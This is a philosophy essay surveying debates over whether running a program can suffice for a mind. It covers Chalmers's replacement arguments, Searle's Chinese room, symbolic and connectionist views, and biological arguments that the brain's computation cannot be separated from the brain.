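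Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) attacked that argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They point out that Bob's experience can change without his experiencing the change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, he has to remember that it used to look red. They suggest that remembering a colour uses some of the same machinery as seeing it. If so, Bob sees blue and remembers the apple as blue when the silicon circuit is on, and he sees red and remembers it as red when the neural circuit is on. The apple never seems to him to have changed, so it isn't strange that he says it hasn't.

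They also describe a version in which the switch swaps Bob's whole brain for an instant silicon copy and destroys the original. The new brain would be just the same if the old one had never existed, so it would be odd to expect it to register a difference from the old one's experiences. They argue that Chalmers's telling makes this easy to miss, because he writes as if an unchanging inner viewer were receiving colours from one circuit and then from the other.

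This is a serious objection to the dancing argument, but it is much weaker against the case of Joe. Joe says that he sees many shades of bright red at a moment when, by hypothesis, he sees hardly any. He isn't comparing what he sees now with what he saw earlier, so no theory of how people remember colours would make him right. Chalmers considered the dancing argument more convincing, but if van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, he would do better to rely on Joe. He would then have only the weaker conclusion that the silicon system feels something, which leaves open whether its experiences are the same as Bob's.

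### A nation and a demon

The chip example is fairly easy to accept, because many people can imagine a conscious robot. Ned Block argued against functionalism with an example that is much harder to accept. As Chalmers reports it, Block pointed out that the people of China could be arranged to have the functional organisation of a brain, with each person playing the part of some component and passing signals to the others, perhaps by radio. Block thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind in addition to the minds of the people taking part.

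Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce a mind, and yet they do. This shows that we shouldn't put much trust in our sense of what is bizarre, but it doesn't show that the nation would have a mind. Block could answer that each of us knows from our own case that neurons can produce a mind, whereas nobody has such evidence about nations.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement again. He imagines tiny people taking over from the neurons one at a time, each doing what the neuron did. By the end, a crowd is controlling a body, much as in Block's example. If the crowd has no experiences, then there was someone like Joe along the way. Chalmers then has the tiny people double up. One of them does the jobs of two, keeping a written record of the state of each component, and then the jobs of four. The process ends with a single worker and a great heap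 of paper, which is the Chinese room running a brain-level program.

The worker in this story, whom Chalmers calls a demon, doesn't understand Chinese, and Chalmers doesn't think we should expect him to. The demon only makes sure that the marks on paper affect one another in the right way. Chalmers attributes the understanding to the whole system. Even if the demon memorised all the records, he would no more share the system's experiences than those of an ant that crawled into his skull. This is close to Wilensky's reply to Searle, that a system may have abilities its host lacks. But Wilensky showed only that Searle hadn't ruled out a mind in the larger system, while Chalmers adds a reason to believe it has one.

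Chalmers accepts that a system with our functional organisation will be conscious even if somebody has built it out of water pipes. In the dilemma reconstructed from Searle's two answers, Chalmers keeps the program purely formal and rejects the claim that the pipes understand nothing.

The pipes raise a difficulty about speed, which Chalmers mentions as a gap in the dancing argument. A man turning valves by hand would be far slower than a neural circuit, so a living brain connected to his pipes would not work normally. Chalmers answers that we could slow the brain down to match. The only remaining possibility would be that changing the speed changes the experience, and he sees little reason to believe that.

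A more serious doubt concerns the lone demon. Neurons in a brain act on one another directly, many of them at the same time, whereas slips of paper in the room affect one another only through the demon. Chalmers grants that this is a "baroque" way to implement the brain's organisation, but insists that the room has real, physical causal organisation. Whether this claim is justified depends on how strictly we read the requirement that a system's parts act on one another as the program's rules describe.

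### Is the right pattern of causes only more syntax?

In 1984 Searle gave a short argument that doesn't involve rooms or pipes. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shapes. Minds have semantics, meaning their thoughts are about things. Syntax isn't enough for semantics. Therefore no program is enough for a mind.

Chalmers replies that Searle confuses programs with their implementations. A program is a syntactic object, but a computer running one is a physical system in which circuits and voltages act on one another, much as neurons do. Dennett had already made a similar point about causal powers. Chalmers concludes that "the right kind of causation" is sufficient for semantics, even if syntax is not.

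This is correct about programs and computers, but Searle's argument can survive it. In *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, Melnyk (1996) restates the argument so that it concerns running a program rather than the program itself. He thinks Searle relies on an account in which a machine runs a program when the changes in its states exactly parallel those the program allows or requires. This includes changes that would happen as well as those that do. If this is all that running a program involves, then programming a machine only relates its internal states to one another according to rules, which means it only gives them a syntax.

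Searle treated it as a conceptual truth that syntax isn't enough for meaning, but Melnyk also gives an argument for this premise. A logician can let the letter F stand for "is French" in one exercise and "is a fish" in the next without changing any of the rules for using F. So the rules don't determine what F means, or whether it means anything.

Melnyk attributes to Searle an account of running a program that is very nearly Chalmers's own definition. Melnyk thinks Searle's argument is probably sound if that account is true of all programs. He therefore defends strong AI with his own rival account of programs, on which Searle's conclusion no longer obviously follows from Searle's other premises. Melnyk adds that the rival account helps people who answer the Chinese room argument by putting the computer inside a robot that can sense and act on its surroundings.

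Chalmers can't easily make the same move, because he wants to keep meaning out of the definition of a program. He says we understand meaning so poorly that it needs a foundation itself. He therefore has to say that a pattern of causes, with some help from a system's surroundings, can give the system's states their meaning, even though a set of rules on paper can't give the letter F its meaning. His reason is that brain states plausibly get their meaning from their causal organisation and causal relations, and an implementation of the brain-level program would have the same organisation. This is reasonable, but Searle would deny it. The argument about syntax therefore again depends on whether mental properties are organisational invariants.

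The theses at issue also differ in strength. Melnyk takes strong AI to be the thesis that, in every possible world, whatever runs the right program has the relevant thought, for example a thought about Vienna. In a note added in 2011, Chalmers claims only that the right computation is enough for a mind given the laws of nature. He allows that under different laws there might be systems with our organisation and no consciousness.

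This brings him closer to Searle than the rest of their dispute suggests, because Searle also took it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough for intentionality.

### Hurricanes, hearts and planets

Chalmers also has a general answer to Searle's comparison of simulated minds with simulated rainstorms. A computer model with the right causal organisation replicates the properties that are organisational invariants and only simulates the rest. Being a hurricane isn't an organisational invariant, because a hurricane must involve wind and air. Digestion and temperature also depend on particular physical features. He sees no obvious requirement of this kind for thinking.

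Harnad thinks this answer confuses two kinds of mirroring. A computer model of the solar system can be as accurate as we like, but nothing in it moves in an orbit or exerts a planet's gravitational pull. The computer has its own physical causes and effects, but they are those of computer hardware and obey different equations from those of planets. The model mirrors the planets only formally, in that we can interpret its symbols as standing for them. The equation x² + y² = r² likewise captures the structure of a circle without being round.

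According to Harnad, nobody makes this mistake about hearts. Unlike an artificial heart, a computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, however faithfully it reproduces the heart's causal structure. People make the mistake about thinking because thinking is invisible to everyone except the thinker. From the outside, a model of a mind could look just like a real one, so nothing reminds us that something is missing.

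Harnad allows that people might build a thinking thing from materials other than neurons. His view, which he calls "dynamism", is that thinking may require physical properties beyond computation, though not necessarily the ones that brains have. He also doubts that engineers could split a mind into a body with sensors and a purely computational core, because he believes that sensing and moving are most of what the brain does, "through and through".

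Chalmers could accept nearly everything Harnad says about planets and hearts. On his definition of implementation, a computer mirrors a brain only if its physical states cause one another in the same pattern as the brain's. It isn't enough that someone can interpret its symbols as standing for neurons. A model of the solar system might meet that condition for planets without moving in an orbit, because orbital motion isn't an organisational invariant. The planet example therefore doesn't show whether thinking is an organisational invariant.

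Harnad's point about invisibility is stronger. If thinking did depend on something other than organisation, nobody could tell by watching the model. But this gives us no reason to believe that it does. We have clear reasons to say that pumping blood requires blood and that a hurricane requires air, but Harnad doesn't identify anything comparable that thinking requires.

### What a believer in the copy still claims

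Chalmers calls his position "minimal computationalism". He holds that the right computation is enough for a mind and that computation provides a general framework for explaining how minds work. He leaves open which kind of computation this is, so the brain doesn't have to resemble a desktop computer and thinking doesn't have to consist of following rules. He allows that the only rules anyone finds may be rules about how neurons affect one another.

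Chalmers also says that the slogan that the mind is to the brain as software is to hardware is an "imperfect expression" of his view, because the mind doesn't seem to be a separate thing that a brain could load and run. Searle aimed his remark about the "whole idea of strong AI" at people who hoped to use that slogan to avoid studying the brain. Chalmers never shared that hope, and he writes that studying neurons is often the best way to find out how a system is organised.

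The explanation claim is much weaker in this version. Harnad accepts that computation can explain how minds work, but only because computer models can explain almost any physical process, from galaxies to gall bladders. He equates this with what Searle called weak AI, which Searle never disputed. Egan (2012) doubts that Chalmers's account fits cognitive science even as a framework, because computational models of cognition typically don't meet his conditions for implementation. So anyone who retreats to a brain-level program gives up strong AI's claim to offer psychologists a separate level of explanation.

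The sufficiency claim is easier to defend. Chalmers considers a different charge of emptiness, that it says nothing special about the mind to say it implements a computation, because every physical process does, including digestion. He answers that the computation a stomach implements isn't what makes it digest food, since a computer could implement the same one without digesting anything. But he claims that a brain does have a mind because of a computation it implements, so anything else that implemented that computation would have a mind too.

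That claim is just as definite when the computation copies a brain. It implies that the water pipes understand Chinese and that the nation has a mind of its own. Searle denied the first implication and Block found the second bizarre, so the claim can't be one that both sides already accept.

The defence would be much less interesting, though not refuted, if only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that a mind requires. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organisational invariance is compatible with this possibility. The laws of nature might prevent any other material from having that organisation. A brain-level program would then still be enough for a mind, but only brains and things made of much the same material could run it. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. He says that we already have artificial limbs, and that there seems to be no reason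 in principle why we couldn't have an artificial neuron.

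## Second defence: the sufficient program need not copy neurons

Chalmers wanted a program that would certainly be enough for a mind, so he had it copy everything about the brain's organisation that might matter. Many computationalists think such a copy includes far more than a mind needs. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a Chinese speaker may include details that contribute nothing to understanding Chinese, as a photocopy of a letter includes its coffee stains. If so, the premise that only a brain-level program would be enough is false. But people who reject the premise have to say which facts about the brain a mind doesn't need.

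### Matching behaviour is too coarse

The coarsest program would copy only a person's behaviour and nothing about the brain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explained what is wrong with this by imagining a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed in advance every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

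Cutrona (2005), in *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room*, describes a similar table for Searle's room. He imagines recording how a native speaker called Zhang responds to every possible sequence of Chinese characters, resetting Zhang each time so that every run seems like the first. Anyone who looked up the recorded answers could then imitate Zhang perfectly.

Nobody could build this table. Cutrona counts about 15,000 available characters and about 10^79 hydrogen atoms in the visible universe. On those figures, there are more possible strings of just 20 characters than there are atoms. A program that simulated Zhang's brain would be tiny by comparison, at 200 to 250 billion billion bits by Cutrona's estimate, which rests on some fairly arbitrary assumptions.

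A supporter of behavioural tests could reply that anything in the real world that talks like Zhang for long must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. That is probably true, but a supporter who says so concedes that what matters is how a system produces its answers. Chalmers adds that even if the right behaviour guaranteed a mind of some kind, it wouldn't guarantee any particular mental state. Someone who hides a pain perfectly may behave just like someone who has no pain.

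A sufficient program that is coarser than a map of the neurons must therefore be finer than Block's table. There are several proposals about what it should contain.

### Symbols that can be rearranged

In their influential Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the AI pioneers Newell and Simon argued that intelligence requires a "physical symbol system", and that such a system has everything general intelligence needs.

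Newell and Simon defined symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger structures, which they called expressions. An expression designates an object if a system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out that process.

Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, gives an example of what symbols can do. If you know that John is married to either Mary or Susan, and then learn that he isn't married to Susan, you can conclude that he is married to Mary. The conclusion depends only on the pattern "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", so it would follow whatever the sentences were about. A machine can therefore draw it by rearranging codes, without any information about marriage.

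On this view, the program can leave out a great deal of neuroscientific detail. It doesn't matter whether the brain stores Q in one cell or spreads it over a million, or what chemistry keeps it there. But the program has to preserve the fact that the same Q occurs in both of your beliefs, since otherwise the conclusion wouldn't follow.

The proposal supports strong AI less than it seems to. Newell and Simon wrote about intelligent action, and Searle could agree that a symbol system might act intelligently while denying that it understood anything. Newell and Simon also claimed only that a large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent, which narrows the search for a sufficient program but does not identify one.

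### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, offered a more general way to decide what to leave out. He thought we have to understand any information-processing system at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, is what the system computes and why. The middle level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the hardware. For the clerk who sorts cards, the top level is putting the numbers in order, the middle level is comparing and swapping neighbouring cards, and the bottom level is the clerk's hands and the cardboard.

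Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that we can't understand perception by studying only neurons and synapses, just as we can't understand flight by studying only feathers. Aerodynamics explains why feathers have the shape they do. He complained that researchers' fascination with mechanisms led them to overestimate how well they understood the problem those mechanisms solve. His earlier paper, *Visual Information Processing*, compared the top level of explanation to thermodynamics, which physicists developed before they could describe matter in terms of its elementary parts.

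The comparison makes it look reasonable to hope to understand minds without first understanding brains. Marr still wanted explanations at all three levels, including the brain's, but he thought researchers had neglected the top one.

The top level also can't supply a sufficient program by itself. Block's table gives the same outputs as a person in conversation for the same inputs, so it matches the person in what it computes. If a program coarser than the neurons is enough for a mind, it has to match at least some of the processing at Marr's middle level.

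### The same algorithm

Pylyshyn made the middle level his standard. He calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to a person if it accounts only for the person's inputs and outputs in the laboratory, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm the person uses to get from one to the other. A calculator and a schoolchild may both add correctly, but the calculator works in binary and uses operations that nobody taught the child, so it is at best weakly equivalent to the child.

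Even when different algorithms give the same answers, an experiment may show which one a person uses. Pylyshyn's main example is an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People memorised a few letters, such as G, A, F and T, then saw one letter and pressed a button to say whether it was in the set. Their answers were nearly always right, so Sternberg could learn very little from the answers alone, and he looked at how long people took.

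The time rose steadily with the size of the set, by about 0.07 seconds for each extra letter in Pylyshyn's illustration. This suggests that people check the letters one by one, though it doesn't feel like that. If they stopped as soon as they found a match, they would check only about half the set on average when the letter was there, but all of it when it wasn't. Each extra letter would then add twice as much time to a "no" as to a "yes". In Sternberg's results it added the same amount to both, which suggests that people go through the whole set even after finding the letter. Pylyshyn grants that the facts are a bit more complicated and that psychologists still disagree about them.

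Two systems need the same basic steps to run the same algorithm. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes a system's functional architecture as the set of primitive operations from which its algorithms are built. In the brain, neurons somehow carry out these operations. A strongly equivalent program has to include the operations but need not copy how neurons carry them out.

Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) proposes that a function isn't part of the fixed architecture if a person's goals or beliefs can change how it works. He applied this test to mental images. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map, picture it, and "look" from one place to another. People took longer when the places were farther apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images are spread out in an inner space. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going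 off at one place as another came on elsewhere, and distance made no difference. He concluded that the earlier delays came from people's knowledge of what it is like to scan a real map.

These experiments show that psychologists can learn something about the mind's program without looking inside the skull. It is less clear that they can find the whole program that way. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that searching every letter at once can produce the same timings as searching one letter after another, if each comparison slows down as the set grows. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects more generally that such evidence can't favour one program over another unless the program's states correspond to types of brain state. If that is right, psychologists can't know which program people run without studying how brains carry it out.

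This partly supports Searle's remark that "we wouldn't bother with AI" if we had to learn how the brain works first. But we might have to study neurons to find a program even if the program doesn't have to copy them.

### Are networks only hardware?

In the 1980s many researchers turned to connectionist models, networks of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and becomes active if the total is high enough. These networks can learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, and they look rather like brains. Connectionists hoped to replace older theories that treated the mind as a system of symbols.

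In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks could at most implement a symbolic program. Their main evidence was that mental abilities come in related groups. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order, but a network could easily have one thought without the other.

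Fodor and Pylyshyn then discussed the facts about brains that connectionists considered important, including speed. A neuron takes some milliseconds to fire, and people can recognise a face in well under a second, so there seems to be time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Connectionists inferred that the mind must do many things at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this concerns how the brain carries out a program, since the same program can run faster or slower on different hardware. They allowed that relative speeds, such as those in Sternberg's experiment, can help psychologists distinguish between algorithms.

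They gave a similar answer about damage. Brains often keep working after losing some cells, whereas losing one part can stop a computer. But a conventional computer could also spread each stored symbol over many parts of its memory, so this doesn't count against symbols either. They suggested checking whether a supposedly brain-like property is also true of an ordinary computer's electronics. For example, electrical activity goes on all over such a machine at once, even if its program carries out one instruction at a time.

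More generally, they argue that a higher level of a system need not resemble the level below. Rocks and rivers consist of protons and other particles, but geology looks nothing like the theory of protons. The Roman poet Lucretius wrongly expected such a resemblance when he supposed that tiny hooks and eyes hold atoms together.

Fodor and Pylyshyn are persuasive about speed and damage. Their case for symbols is more open to doubt, because it assumes that networks can't combine ideas reliably unless they implement symbols. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported, in *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, that they had trained a network to follow instructions in an invented language. It applied new words in unfamiliar combinations about as well as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the training had led the network to implement symbols.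 This dispute matters little to the question about copying the brain, because neither a symbolic program nor an artificial network copies anyone's neurons.

### Whether Searle attacked the wrong program

The American philosopher Georges Rey thought that Searle had aimed his argument at a kind of program that no serious computationalist would defend. In *Searle's Misunderstandings of Functionalism and Strong AI* (2002), he complained that Searle treats understanding Chinese as having a conversation manual that pairs incoming symbols with suitable replies. That would be close to Block's table. Functionalists care about how a system produces its replies, so they don't consider passing a conversational test enough for understanding.

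Rey sketched what he called a "modest mind" instead. It can perceive its surroundings, draw conclusions, and make decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. It understands Chinese by translating the sentences into the internal code it uses for everything else. Rey argued that to explain what this system does, we would have to credit it with the same sorts of thoughts as an ordinary Chinese speaker.

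Rey's program is a much better candidate for a sufficient program than a manual, and it doesn't copy neurons. But Searle never restricted his argument to manuals. He could take Rey's program into the room, work through it by hand, and report that he still understood no Chinese. Rey's proposal makes it more plausible that the whole system understands, because the system now contains far more than a list of replies, but it gives Searle no new reason to accept the systems reply.

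### Hardware to one science, program to another

William Lycan, another American philosopher, questioned the division between program and hardware. In *Consciousness* (1987) he argued that nature has many levels, and that what counts as hardware at one level counts as program at the level below. A psychologist treats a neuron as hardware, while for a molecular biologist "neuron" names a job that many different arrangements of molecules can do. Lycan therefore regarded the identity theory as a special case of functionalism that places every mental state at the level of nerve cells, and he found it implausible that they all belong there.

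The premise that a sufficient program must copy the brain looks less drastic given that even a neuron-by-neuron program leaves out nearly everything about a neuron except how it responds to signals. Someone who accepts that much abstraction can't object to abstraction in general, and needs a reason for requiring the program to model individual neurons.

People who want to abstract further also need to say where to stop. Chalmers's replacement argument begins with one neuron and a chip that does the same job. Suppose surgeons replace a circuit of a thousand neurons with a device that gives the same outputs but computes them differently, and then do the same to a million neurons. Eventually a single device replaces the whole brain, and it could be Block's table. Chalmers avoids this result by allowing only "sufficiently small parts" to be replaced, but he doesn't say how small. Pylyshyn would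 presumably stop where the replacement changes the algorithm. That rule is sensible, but nobody has shown that having a mind depends on the algorithm.

### The Churchlands' middle position

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which *Scientific American* published alongside an article by Searle, Paul and Patricia Churchland took a position between Searle and his opponents. They agreed with him that behaviour isn't enough and that the old symbolic programs would probably fail. Their reason was that such programs performed badly, especially at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising things. They thought a machine might do much better with the brain's functional architecture, in which huge numbers of simple units work in parallel, respond by degrees, and send signals back to the units that feed them.

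The Churchlands saw no reason in principle why an artificial machine of this kind couldn't think, and they doubted that it would need the brain's chemistry. They also rejected Searle's claim that rules for handling symbols can never produce meaning. They illustrated their objection with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because the magnet's waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to see. In the same way, they argued, Searle's failure to find any understanding in his room doesn't show that the right sort of activity could never produce it.

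The magnet analogy shows that Searle needs more than an intuition about the room, but not that anything in the room understands. Physicists had independent evidence about light, and nobody has comparable evidence about rooms full of symbols.

The Churchlands disagree with Fodor and Pylyshyn about which facts about the brain to leave out. They leave out the chemistry and the exact wiring of any one person's brain, but they keep the parallel architecture, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regard as hardware. If performance were the only reason to keep it, a fast enough conventional computer could simulate it and do equally well. To still insist on a parallel machine, the Churchlands would need to say that the physical arrangement matters for its own sake.

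### What two speakers of Chinese have in common

Suppose that all these proposals fail, and that only a brain-level program is enough for a mind. Would it still explain how minds work?

Brains differ, which is a difficulty for the claim that a sufficient program must copy one. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different cells and connections produced almost the same rhythm. Human brains have vastly more cells, so two of them have far more room to differ while doing the same thing.

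Gerald Edelman, whom Chalmers quotes, argued in 1989 that "enormous individual variation" made it very unlikely that brains were Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Chalmers replied that computationalism can accept such variation, even if the right description is a very detailed one about individual neurons. This reply convincingly defends the sufficiency claim, since Zhang and her neighbour Li could have quite different brain-level programs, each sufficient for a mind.

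The explanation claim is harder to defend. Chalmers argues that causal organisation determines behaviour, and that a neuron's makeup matters only because it determines what the neuron does. A program that captures the organisation should therefore explain the behaviour, however fine its grain. In a 2011 note, he narrowed the claim. His argument best supports the version that computation can explain whatever about cognition has a mechanistic explanation.

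A small skill of Mandarin speakers shows how far this defence goes. In Mandarin, "hello" is *nǐ hǎo*, and each syllable on its own has the low third tone. When two third-tone syllables come together, speakers pronounce the first with the rising second tone. They do this without thinking, even with names they have never heard.

Zhang's brain-level program would explain in great detail why her voice rose on a particular occasion. It would even predict what would have happened if a certain cell had failed to fire. So Chalmers is right that a fine-grained causal description can explain something. But suppose that Zhang and Li both see a new brand name for the first time and both raise its first syllable. Their two programs would give two enormous explanations in terms of different neurons, and neither would mention what the speakers have in common. The rule about tones covers both of them in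 one sentence. (It is also something that a person can understand. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, points out that levels of description matter partly because of how they help cognitive scientists to understand.)

Chalmers's answer is that anything that implements a complicated computation also implements many simpler ones. Zhang's and Li's brains could therefore both implement a small program for tones, along with the vast programs that describe their neurons. The premise doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what is enough for a mind, and a program can explain one skill without being enough for a mind, as when a simple speech synthesiser follows the rule about tones.

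This saves much of computational psychology, but not the explanation claim as Searle described it. Supporters of strong AI thought that a program that enabled a machine to understand stories would also explain how people understand them. If only a brain-level program will do, the program sufficient for Zhang's mind is far too specific to explain what she shares with Li, and a program that does explain it is far too simple to produce a mind. Searle was therefore right that copying the brain gives up much of what strong AI promised to explain. The sufficiency claim is unaffected, since a program can produce a mind without explaining what minds have in common.

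### Whether the level above the neurons is real

The rule about tones helps only if it describes something real in the speakers. Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, summarises Searle's view as being that there is nothing in a brain except neurophysiology and conscious experience. If neither Zhang nor Li can become conscious of following the rule, Searle would deny that they follow it.

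Hobbs replied that the same reasoning would get rid of immune systems and geological faults, which are also large-scale arrangements of matter. He distinguished levels of description, which are ways of talking that help us understand things, from levels of organisation, which exist whether or not anyone talks about them. Botanists may once have found it useful to describe plants as acting on purpose, but they never regarded purpose as a level of organisation, because the chemistry turned out to be simple enough to understand without it. Hobbs thought that symbols in the mind were at least a useful level of description. He left open whether they would be dropped, as purpose in plants was, or prove as real as tissues and organs.

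The rule can be real without being written down anywhere in the brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that engineers can build a whole program into a machine's wiring, so that the machine follows the rules without containing any statement of them.

Pylyshyn's strongest reason for believing in a higher level comes from everyday explanations. People came to his lecture because they believed there would be a lecture in that room at that time. One person may have seen a poster and another may have had a phone call, and no physical description would pick out everything that could have given them this belief. From this explanation we can also work out what would have kept them away, such as hearing about a bomb scare. Brain-level programs could in principle predict where each person would go, but on their account it would be a coincidence that everyone ended up in the same room.

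This is a good argument that there is some level above the neurons. It doesn't show that the level consists of a program, and predicting people's behaviour won't settle that either. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a language model on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every case, the resulting system, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that it could also do things no person can, such as recall far longer lists of digits. In Pylyshyn's terms, Centaur may be weakly equivalent to people over a wide range of experiments without being strongly equivalent to them.

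## The view that the brain's program cannot be separated from the brain

Chalmers imagined copying a brain neuron by neuron and Pylyshyn hoped to leave the neurons out, but both assumed that something other than a brain could run the resulting program. Several philosophers and neuroscientists reject this assumption. Many of them accept that brains compute, but they deny that the computation could be separated from the brain and run on another material, as a laptop can take over a clerk's sorting procedure.

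People hold this view in weaker and stronger forms. Some think that other materials could in principle do what brain tissue does, but that the laws of nature leave very few candidates. Others rule out digital computers but allow that a different kind of machine might succeed, which is close to what Searle thought. The strongest form holds that only living things can have minds, or at least conscious ones. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, states this restriction precisely as the claim that, given the laws of nature, being conscious requires having biological states.

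Most of these writers discuss consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, rather than Searle's example of understanding Chinese. Even if they are right, a program might still be enough for some mental abilities.

Computationalists tend to give all of them the same answer. If some chemical or continuous process affects what the brain does next, a detailed enough program can describe that effect, and a machine running the program can reproduce it.

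This answer assumes that the physical Church–Turing thesis is true of the brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) identifies this as one of several claims that computationalism about the mind rests on, each of which can be disputed separately. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, distinguishes two versions of the thesis in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. The bold version, which Seth finds unconvincing, is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system does. He points out that digital computers can only approximate processes that vary continuously. Chalmers had already answered this objection by pointing to the noise in real brains.

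### Nitric oxide and the silicon neuron

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that suitable materials are rare. Putnam had thought multiple realisability "overwhelmingly probable". In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) treats this as an empirical conjecture and argues that neuroscience since 1967 has made it look much less likely. Her reason is that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. A mousetrap only has to catch mice, so it can be made of wood, steel or plastic. If it also had to float, conduct electricity and survive a fire, far fewer materials would work.

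Cao thinks that the parts of a brain are like the second mousetrap, because evolution did not keep their jobs separate. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also carries signals between neurons. Seth cites a 2023 finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some of a neuron's firing, which we think of as its signal, protects the cell from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen.

Nitric oxide, one of Cao's examples, is a problem for Chalmers's silicon chips. Each chip is supposed to respond to incoming signals exactly as the neuron it replaced did. It is easy to picture a chip doing this for signals that arrive at a synapse, where it could have a sensor. But nitric oxide diffuses freely across cell membranes, so a cell that releases it can affect neighbours it shares no synapse with, and the gas can act deep inside them. A chip that did the neuron's whole job would need to detect the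 gas at a huge number of places, more than Seth considers feasible. It would also need to release the gas in the right amounts for as long as it had living neighbours.

A defender of strong AI can answer by replacing the gas as well. A program could divide a simulated piece of brain tissue into tiny cubes and store the amount of nitric oxide in each. At every step, it would raise the amount wherever an active cell releases the gas, move some into neighbouring cubes, and lower the amount as the gas breaks down. It would then adjust each simulated cell according to the amounts in the cubes the cell occupies. These rules don't specify what the system must be made of, and Chalmers's kind of automaton can include them. So nitric oxide doesn't prevent a brain-level program from existing.

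This answer doesn't beg the question against Cao, because she is a functionalist. She says that her doubts about silicon neurons are compatible with Chalmers's claim that systems with the same organisation always have the same mental states. She doubts that anything very different from a brain could have a brain's organisation.

Part of the problem is that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Cao argues that these demands can add up until a simulation is physically impossible in the time and space available, even if a computer could run it in theory. She also doesn't think we can let the simulation run slowly, as Chalmers was willing to do, because what a mental state does depends partly on how fast it does it. A fear of snakes, for example, would hardly function as fear if it took a year to make someone jump.

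Cao also gives the example of a green duplicate of the brain. Although the brain's greyish pink colour has nothing to do with how it works, a green duplicate is probably impossible, because there is probably no set of materials that looks green and can also do everything brain tissue does.

Her argument helps strong AI in one respect. She thinks Block's conversation machine has no mind because the laws of nature wouldn't let it have the right organisation, so it is a mistake to describe it as having that organisation. Searle's water pipes would presumably fail for the same reason. If they can't do everything that a Chinese speaker's brain does, they aren't running the program, so they can't be a counterexample to the claim that running it is enough.

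Chalmers's replacement argument is also weaker if the brain's program cannot be separated from the brain. According to Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change a brain's internal workings and its owner's behavior. Seth adds that we learn little about our world by imagining things that its laws forbid. Defenders of the argument could accept chips that only approximate neurons, but the story of Joe at the basketball game works only if his judgments stay exactly the same, and approximate copies don't guarantee that. Chips whose errors were no larger than the brain's own noise might be good enough, if anyone could make them.

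How far Cao's argument reaches depends on how much of the brain's chemistry a mind needs. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compared the brain to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape despite constant changes in the air. Living things keep working through many kinds of disturbance, so the patterns that matter may be visible only in a description coarser than single cells. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful but isn't sure that they exist. She is more optimistic about machines that match one narrow ability under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter in those cases. Her doubts are about machines matching everything a typical brain does. Strong AI does need a whole mind, but the sufficiency claim doesn't require that mind to be human.

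### "The algorithm is the substrate"

Cao's argument allows for a program that only brain-like things can run. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the distinction between a program and its hardware doesn't fit the brain. They proposed a view called biological computationalism in 2025 and summarised it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026).

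Milinkovic and Aru begin by arguing that the brain's computation is hybrid. A neuron either fires or doesn't, like a digital switch, but the voltages and chemical concentrations around it change continuously. They affect when the neuron fires, and its firing changes them.

Milinkovic and Aru also hold that the brain's levels cannot be separated. A technician can replace a laptop's memory chip without changing any of its programs. In a brain, they argue, causation runs simultaneously through ion channels (the pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell), the branches of single neurons, circuits and whole-brain activity. On their view, a change to what looks like hardware therefore changes the computation.

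Finally, they say that the computation depends on metabolism. The brain's limited energy supply affects what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

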